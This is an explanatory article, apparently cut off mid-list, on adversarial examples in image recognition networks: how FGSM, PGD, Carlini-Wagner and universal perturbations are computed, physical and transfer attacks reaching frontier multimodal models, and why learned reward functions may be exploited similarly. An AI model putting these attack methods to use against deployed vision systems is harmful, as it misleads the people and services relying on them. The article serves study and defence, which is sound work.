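# Adversarial examples in image recognition networks and what they suggest about the fragility of learned objectives

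## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. Researchers have studied these examples most closely in image recognition, where the alteration can be too faint to see. They are a security problem, and they also raise doubts about what a network has learned when it labels ordinary images correctly.

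*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image recognition network from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added a faint pattern of coloured noise, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person, both pictures show the same panda. The network labelled the noise alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the noise does not contain a hidden gibbon.

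The change to each number in the image was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on common misunderstandings of the subject, adds that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture at all, so saving this panda image as a normal file would erase it. OpenAI's lay account of the same case cites research in which other adversarial examples still worked after being printed on paper.

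The KDnuggets article also distinguishes adversarial examples from "rubbish class" examples, which are meaningless images that fit none of a network's classes but that the network assigns to one with high confidence. The altered panda image does have a correct class, which the network had given for an almost identical picture.

### How a classifier turns pixels into a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, are 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. A typical input from ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, is 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each class.

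The function consists of many small units called neurons. As Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, set out, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ:

y = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. The last layer produces the class scores. A formula called softmax turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become 67%, 24% and 9%. The "confidence" in the panda example is a softmax probability, and softmax does not guarantee that a network with 99% confidence is right 99 times in 100.

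The weights start as more or less random numbers. People supply a training set of images with correct labels, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is 0.55 for the original panda and at least 4.96 for the altered one, where the network gives "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%. Training adjusts the weights to make the total loss over the training set as small as possible.

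It does so using the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all these rates in one pass, working backwards from the last layer with the chain rule of calculus. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for batch after batch of images.

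*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, explains that the calculation used to find the slope of the loss for each weight can also find its slope for each pixel. An attacker can therefore hold the weights fixed and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss until the network gets the picture wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda picture with a single step of this kind, which they named the fast gradient sign method.

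### How large a change counts as small

No program can check whether a person would see a relevant change, so researchers put a distance in its place. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to the input, and it means something only together with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. If δ is the list of changes to all the numbers in the image, the two usual norms are

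‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel at once, but no single pixel value by more than a set amount. An L2 limit caps the straight-line length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales it to between 0 and 1 before the network receives it. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value move by up to eight steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full eight steps, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which is enough to move every value by a little over two steps, or a single value by half its range. *VanillaBench*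 (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 defended models, therefore treats the L2 setting as the weaker threat.

The usual L∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255. Changing every value by that much moves an image an L2 distance of about 6, whereas two ImageNet images are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

A budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows about the model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, adds the attacker's goal, which is one particular wrong label in a targeted attack and any wrong label in an untargeted attack.

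An attacker's knowledge of a system falls between two extremes. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges in its guide to attacks on machine learning that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but explains that assuming it tests a system against the worst case. Secrecy also protects a model less than it seems to, because an adversarial example made with one model can fool another, which is called transfer. An attacker without access can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples with it, and use them against the target.

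Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing perturbations. A small L∞ bound is best understood as a laboratory condition. A network that fails under it has failed a modest test, and the bound is easy to state and to compare across models.

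Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use a strict definition, under which an image counts only if no change within the budget makes the model misclassify it. Nobody can check every such change, so in practice an image counts if a set of strong attacks fails on it. A published figure for robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. *RobustBench* (2020), the standard public ranking of defended models, uses a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack because researchers testing their own defences had often overestimated their robustness.

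A network can have high clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255. Blind guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, which resulted from years of work on defences, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same budget.

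### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested the seemingly obvious assumption that if a network classifies an image correctly, it will also correctly classify any image extremely close to it. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network assign x + r to l, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. This optimisation problem can't feasibly be solved exactly for a deep network, but a standard numerical method found good approximate solutions for every image they tried.

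In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, then a leading image recognition network, labelled each of them an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They had expected such changes to depend on the particular training run, and were surprised that many also caused errors in networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely different images.

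In the same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, a computer security group, published a closely related method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online version 2017). They studied classifiers that separate harmless files from malicious ones. Their attack used gradient descent to change a malicious file, within a maximum distance from the original, until the classifier scored it as harmless. For PDF files they allowed only additions, because removing content tends to break the file. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious PDF past a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of keyword counts. An attacker who did not know the classifier did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 samples.

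Small neural networks at first appeared much harder to evade in these tests because of a weakness in the attack. Their scores were nearly flat across large regions, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, it got around the flat regions.

Biggio and Roli object to histories of adversarial examples that begin with deep networks, because two groups had already shown in 2004 that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter without making the message hard to read. NIST traces the idea back further, to theoretical work from 1988. Biggio and Roli are right about priority, but the image results showed a greater contrast, since invisible changes defeated networks that were among the best in existence at recognising objects.

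### Chance, a new setting, and a search for the worst case

Trusov and colleagues note that training gives reason to expect accuracy only on inputs from the same source as the training data. Some departures from that source harm accuracy far more than others.

Chance variation is the mildest way for new images to differ from earlier ones. Camera grain or a shaking hand can make a new photograph of a cat slightly different from earlier ones, but these differences are unrelated to the network's weaknesses, and most of them cancel out. A change of setting is more serious. A network trained on sunny streets may have to work in fog, or one trained on images from one hospital's scanner may receive images from another. The errors can be numerous and systematic, but nobody has picked the inputs because the network gets them wrong. In a deliberate search, someone does pick inputs for that reason,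 and uses the network's errors to choose which input to try next.

The three kinds of test measure different quantities. If L is the loss of a network f on an image x with the correct label y, ordinary testing estimates the average of L(f(x), y) over images from the original source. Testing in a new setting estimates the same average over images from another source. An adversarial test finds, for each image, the largest value that L(f(x + δ), y) can take for any δ within the budget, then averages these values. A network can do very well on the first two tests and fail the third, because searching around each image can find errors that are too rare to have much effect on the first two averages.

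Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and changes found by search on the classification of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two of their small neural networks, while searched changes of about 0.06 caused an error on every image. When they raised the random noise to 1, people could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. Robustness to random noise is thus poor evidence of robustness to changes found by search. All these changes put an input out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the model's training data, so anyone who bases an argument on that term needs to specify which kind of change they mean.

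### From labels to scores

Any process that adjusts a network's inputs to raise its output is carrying out this kind of search, even if no one involved has bad intentions. It will find errors that raise the output as readily as it finds real improvements.

Much of current AI training has this form. A reward model is a network that learns from human preferences to score outputs. For example, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a value function is a learned estimate of future reward from a given state, such as the chance of winning from a position in a board game. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, also use "value function" more broadly,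 for a function that scores how good an outcome is. All of these are learned objectives, meaning trained functions whose output another process tries to increase.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that even if a function judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs, it is not safe to use it to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones. Salvatore and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment and suspect that the full problem may be harder. A network that labels images well still makes errors on inputs very close to ordinary images, and a network that scores outcomes may have similar errors.

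The image results do not settle this, because optimising a reward model differs from attacking an image classifier in ways that could make errors either easier or harder to find. The optimising process often has no limit keeping it near the training data, so it has more room to find errors, but it may be unable to adjust its inputs as finely as an attacker adjusts pixels. The right answer is also harder to know. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels move by one step in 255, but someone has to examine an unusual output with a very high score to find out whether it is excellent or worthless.

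## How the perturbations are computed

An attack is training turned round: the weights stay fixed, and the program changes the pixels, usually to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the change. No computer can try every δ. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by the full budget, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ combinations. Attackers therefore look for a good approximation, usually by using the gradient.

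### The worst change to a linear score

For a linear classifier, no approximation is necessary. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products, which gives the score w·x. After a change δ, the score is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

so it has shifted by w·δ, the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. Each product involves only one pixel value, which means that the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises a value by the full ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. In symbols, the worst change is δ = ε·sign(w), and the shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes with their signs ignored. No change within the budget can do better, because no single product can exceed ε|wᵢ|.

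An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 8/255, each value contributes about 0.0003 to the shift. In an adversarial perturbation, all the contributions have the same sign, so they add up to about 47. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, about half the contributions are positive and half are negative, so most of them cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.12. The adversarial perturbation is √150,528, or about 388, times as effective as the random one, although both change every value by the same amount.

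If the score in this example is the difference between the scores of two classes, a shift of 0.12 changes the softmax odds between them by 13%, while a shift of 47 changes them by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The ratio between the two shifts depends on image size. With the same weights and budget, a CIFAR-10 image gives shifts of about 0.96 and 0.017, a ratio of 55.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived this result, tested it on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 according to the signs of the weights, the error rate rose to 99%. This budget is much larger than 8/255, but people can still read the digits, which are almost purely black and white. The added pattern does not look like a 3 or a 7.

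### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that leads from pixels to a score. Near any particular image, however, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels does the job of w. For a very small change δ, the loss rises by about ∇ₓL·δ, where ∇ₓL is that gradient. Putting it in place of w gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

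The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and uses backpropagation to find the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker then adds ε to each value with a positive slope, subtracts ε from each value with a negative slope, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. A value with a gentle slope moves as far as one with a steep slope because the L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another.

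This version is untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker goes down the slope of the loss for the chosen label t instead, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

In the original tests, with a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier for all ten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a similar network got 87.15% wrong with a budget of 0.1 in rescaled pixel values. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 to reduce an MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4%. These figures are of historical interest because the MNIST budgets are eight to ten times the 8/255 now usual for colour images, and all the networks are tiny by current standards.

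On harder images, FGSM gains little from a larger perturbation budget. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), another survey, cites a test on ImageNet in which the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget increased sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. The gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, so a long step in that direction can reach a point where the description is no longer accurate.

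### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and compute the gradient again after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack in the field. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
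2. Compute the gradient at the current point, and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region, by returning any value that has gone past the limit to the limit itself.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times. Then restart from another random point, and keep the most damaging result.

As a formula, one round is

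xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π stands for the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight brightness steps and moved each value by two at a time. A red value of 120 that starts at 121 and keeps going up reaches 123, 125 and 127. The next move would take it to 129, and the projection sets it back to 128. If the slope for that pixel then changes sign, because the other pixels have changed in the meantime, the value starts to come down again. FGSM cannot make this kind of correction.

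With an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself rather than its signs, and the projection scales down the whole change when its straight-line length exceeds ε.

Taking several small steps instead of one full step fools an ordinary network much more often. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with a budget of 16/255. One full step fooled it on 49.2% of 1,000 images, and ten small steps fooled it on 99.6%.

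How robust an attack-resistant network appears depends partly on the number of steps and restarts in the attack. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Their similarly trained MNIST network scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under forty steps of PGD, and 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty restarts. A researcher who had used only FGSM would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

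To see whether an even longer search would find more, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does. The experiment supports this for their networks, but it does not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss that no gradient leads to. PGD also depends on the gradient being informative, and Biggio's group had already seen a gradient search stall on the flat parts of a network's score.

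### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the damage and look for the smallest change that achieves it. Their attack is targeted. For a chosen label t, it minimises

‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ)

with the pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The first part measures the size of the change in whichever norm the attacker has chosen (the L2 version squares it). The second part penalises failure. Writing Z for the network's class scores before softmax, it is

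f(x′) = max(highest Z among the other classes − Z for class t, 0)

This term is positive while any other class has a higher score than t, and zero once none does. From then on, only shrinking the change to the image lowers the total.

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and reaching the target label. If c is too small, the program never reaches the target label, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, trying twenty values for each image with up to 10,000 optimisation steps per value. To keep the pixels in range, they write each one as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any u, and let the optimiser change u freely. The attacker can also require the score for t to exceed the others by a set margin, which produces examples that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

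Szegedy and colleagues had used the same general form in 2013, with the ordinary training loss as the second part. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for that part and found that the training loss did worst, producing changes up to about three times as large as those from the best candidate. This is because, when a network is almost certain of a label, softmax keeps its probabilities nearly constant when the pixels change slightly, even though the scores before softmax still respond. The gradient is therefore close to zero where the attack begins. One early defence happened to exaggerate this effect so much that computers rounded the gradient to zero, which stopped older attacks but not Carlini and Wagner's.

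Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on Inception v3, a Google network for ImageNet, using 1,000 images that it classified correctly. With randomly chosen target labels, the L∞ version of the attack succeeded every time, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.006, or about one and a half brightness steps. When the target was the hardest of 100 labels they tried for each image, the attack still succeeded every time, with an average largest change of 0.01. FGSM reached a random target label on only 2% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. When any wrong label counted as success, FGSM succeeded every time with a change of 0.004.

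Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. With 1,000 classes, nearly any push away from the correct label leads to some wrong one, whereas reaching a particular wrong label requires a more careful search. An attacker who can carry out targeted attacks can always carry out an untargeted one by trying each wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original image.

Carlini and Wagner also rounded every altered image to whole brightness steps before counting it as a success, and repaired it if the rounding had stopped it from fooling the network. Their images would therefore still work after being saved as ordinary files, unlike the famous panda. Each image took at most a few minutes to compute.

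### One perturbation for every image

All these methods compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would alter the network's label for most images. Their program goes through a set of images one by one and adds the current change, v, to each. If the label stays the same, the program computes the smallest extra change that would alter it, adds this to v, and projects v back to within the allowed size. It repeats this over the whole set until v alters the labels of enough images.

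Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the perturbation v to 10 brightness steps out of 255 and computed it from 10,000 ImageNet training images. Adding it to 50,000 images not used in the calculation changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they tested. These percentages are not error rates, because the networks had already mislabeled some of the images. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The networks assigned most of the altered images to a few classes, which the researchers suspect take up large regions of the space of possible images.

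An attacker with such a perturbation only has to add it to each new picture, without computing a gradient. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels given by each of the other five networks.

### Printed pictures and physical objects

A camera adds blur, glare and colour changes, so an attacker cannot control the exact pixel values that reach the network. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work under these conditions. They gave Inception v3 mobile phone photos of printed adversarial images, and it still misclassified a significant fraction of them. They expected attackers to do better by accounting for the effects of printing and photography when computing the perturbations.

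*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a later repetition of this experiment, in which altered versions of six images were printed, photographed with an iPhone and cropped automatically. Perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed the changes made with plain FGSM and PGD, and the network classified the photographs correctly. When the calculation allowed for the distortion, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The test is small, and plain FGSM did worse in it than in Kurakin's, but both suggest that printing is an obstacle an attacker can plan for.

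Other researchers have altered objects themselves. Eykholt and colleagues altered road signs, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports high success rates in drive-by tests. Changes to an object can be visible. A driver still recognizes a stop sign with a sticker on it, so the altered sign can be an adversarial example even if the change exceeds every small norm limit.

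### Fooling images: a search with no closeness limit

All the attacks described so far keep the image recognisable as the original. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped that requirement. They started from images that showed nothing and searched for whatever would give a class the highest possible score.

Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their searches with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The program keeps the best image so far for every class. It picks one of these images, changes it at random, and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaces the old one. They stored images in two ways. In one, every pixel value could change independently, which tends to produce something like television static. In the other, a small formula generated the whole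 picture, so one random change could affect many pixels at once and produce stripes, symmetry or repeated shapes.

Both versions soon found unrecognisable images that a network trained on MNIST labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The static-like images took fewer than 50 rounds of evolution.

High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. The static-like images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% on AlexNet after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with a confidence of at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs, and many scored above 99%.

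Once people know the label, they can often see how the image relates to it. The "starfish" image contains the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The evolutionary process produced features that set one class apart from the others, and it was not rewarded for adding the rest of the object. Many images repeat one element many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped a little, so a picture with more rows of buttons than any real remote control could score higher than one with fewer.

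The same kind of formula can draw recognisable objects. On a website called Picbreeder, visitors choose the pictures they like and the program breeds new ones from them. This process produced pictures that both other people and AlexNet could recognise. The lack of a recognisable starfish therefore came from selecting images by the network's score instead of by human choice, rather than from a limit of the formulas.

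Goodfellow and colleagues thought the evolutionary search was more elaborate than necessary. When they fed random noise to a maxout network, it assigned 98.35% of the images to some digit with a probability above one half. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from random noise was usually enough to produce an image that the network assigned to a chosen class. This worked every time for frogs and trucks, about a quarter of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average. They argued that the striking patterns came from Nguyen and colleagues' method of generating images, and that much duller images would also have fooled the network.

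Part of the problem is that softmax divides 100% among the known classes and leaves no room for "none of these". When Goodfellow and colleagues gave each digit a separate probability instead, the error rate on noise fell, but only to 68%. Nguyen and colleagues tried retraining the digit network with the fooling images as an additional class, but a new search still found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of this.

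Fooling images are "rubbish class" examples rather than adversarial ones, but they resemble what happens when a learned score serves as a goal more closely than the other results here do. The search had no limit keeping it near real photographs, and it ended at images that were useless as pictures of a starfish but received nearly perfect starfish scores from the network.

### Transfer, from small classifiers to frontier models

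Wang and colleagues sort black-box attacks by what information the attacker gets from the target. If the target returns class scores, the attacker can submit many slightly different images and track how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker can still look for points where the label changes. In the third type, transfer, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and submits only the finished image to the target. Transfer often works if the two networks have learned to rely on the same patterns.

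An attack that fits the substitute too closely transfers badly. On ResNet-50, the substitute that Wang and colleagues used to make their examples, ten small steps fooled the network on 99.6% of images and one large step on 49.2%. The single step transferred better. It fooled VGG-16, a network of an older design, on 54.6% of images, compared with 36.5% for the ten steps. On a vision transformer, which has a very different structure, the single step succeeded on 11.9% and the ten steps on 7.5%. The later steps evidently exploit peculiarities of the substitute that other networks do not share. Researchers have published more than a hundred methods to reduce this effect, and one of the best in the same comparison fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% of images and the vision transformer on 46.3%.

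Transfer also works on frontier multimodal models, which are large AI systems that take pictures as well as text, even though their weights are private and they answer in sentences rather than with one of 1,000 labels. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, published in September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues made altered pictures using only three openly available encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers representing its content. They did not use the target models while making the pictures. The average success rate on ten frontier models was 77.1%, and the lowest was 62.3%. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1.

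The perturbation limit was 16/255 in the L∞ norm, four times the usual limit for ImageNet classifiers, so a careful observer may be able to see some of the changes. Each attack was targeted, altering one picture so that the model would report the content of an unrelated picture instead. The model captioned both the altered picture and the target picture, and a second AI model scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.5 counted as a success. This standard is loose, since a caption that gets only part of the target scene may pass. However, accidental similarity cannot explain much of the result, because the weakest attack in the same comparison succeeded only 0.6% of the time. When six of the models answered questions about the altered pictures, their average accuracy also fell, from 60.7% to 16.1%.

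Success depends heavily on the budget. On those six models, it was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

Nie and colleagues varied how much GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned before answering and found that more reasoning did not consistently protect them from the attack. For GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high effort. A likely explanation is that the reasoning starts from what the model has already taken the picture to show, so more of it can just elaborate the mistake.

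Other groups report similar results with different methods. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also without querying the target models. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a similar judging procedure. The attack succeeded on 36.8% of image pairs for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, an average of 53.2%. On images from another collection, ObjectNet, the average was 34.3%.

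These rates are lower than those from September, but they do not show that the newer models are more robust. The two groups used different attacks, pictures and judge models, and Shahgir and colleagues found that the pictures alone had a large effect. They also confirmed that a larger budget makes an attack much more successful. On six open models, their attack succeeded 69.0% of the time at 16/255 and 25.4% at 8/255.

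## Why small changes are enough

A network can label 95% of new photographs correctly and still mislabel a version of almost every one that differs by only a few brightness steps per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered this, compared the errors to the rational numbers. A real number chosen at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Errors might likewise be too rare to turn up in a test set and still lie next to every image. The analogy shows that the two facts are compatible, but it doesn't explain why training produces errors arranged this way. Researchers have since looked for an explanation in the near-linear behaviour of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and how networks learn from limited data.

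### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear rather than too complicated. Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, although the whole network is not a linear classifier. The most common non-linear function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of image space. If those regions are large compared with the perturbation, tiny changes add up as they do in a linear score.

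To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted a digit image by increasing amounts in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and recorded the ten class scores. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur only in tiny pockets of the input space. They also tried an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a learned pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images.

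Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a change in the image that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a maxout network and tested them on two simpler models, a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3%.

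Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the shift in a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but the score does too, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifier misread 99% of the digits took a change with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. An equal change to every pixel is about seven times as long in the larger format, so the change per pixel was nearly the same at both sizes and no harder to see in the larger images.

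They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and add up the pixels in the right half. An attacker can change its answer only by making the right half so much lighter or darker that a person would change their answer too.

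Despite these objections, the argument is right that the advantage of a searched change over a random one grows with the number of pixels. But linearity alone can't predict which classifiers will have invisible adversarial examples.

Tanay and Griffin argue that real images occupy a thin sheet within image space, and that a boundary can separate the classes on the sheet while lying almost flat against it. Suppose that every example has a first coordinate of 1 or −1, depending on its class, and a second coordinate very close to 0. The rule "first coordinate plus ten times the second is positive" classifies all these examples correctly. But the point (1, 0) is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the boundary, whereas a boundary at right angles to the first axis would be at distance 1. The tilt doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary data, so training for accuracy doesn't discourage it. Tanay and Griffin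 found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt, but they worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers.

### Networks with random weights

Networks have this sensitivity even before training. In 2020 Daniely and Schacham proved this for fully connected networks with random weights in which each layer is narrower than the last. In a typical network like this, for an input x with d values, some change of size about ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of the output. This size is the root-mean-square of the input values. For a photograph it is about 0.5, close to the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, although the theorem leaves out constant factors. Bartlett and colleagues then weakened the condition on layer widths and showed that one gradient step is enough to flip the sign, and Montanari and Wu removed the condition.

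Image networks are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the proof that adversarial examples exist to convolutional networks with random weights. One version of the proof assumes that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Half of all rotated copies of an input then give a positive output and half a negative one. In a high-dimensional space, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half the space, so nearly every copy has a close neighbour with the opposite sign. Because the first layer's weights are random, the original input is as likely to have such a neighbour as any of its rotated copies.

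That proof does not show how to find the neighbour. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d finds it, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of weights. If f is the output, whose sign gives the label, their argument rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability:

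1. The output is bounded: |f(x)| ≤ a.
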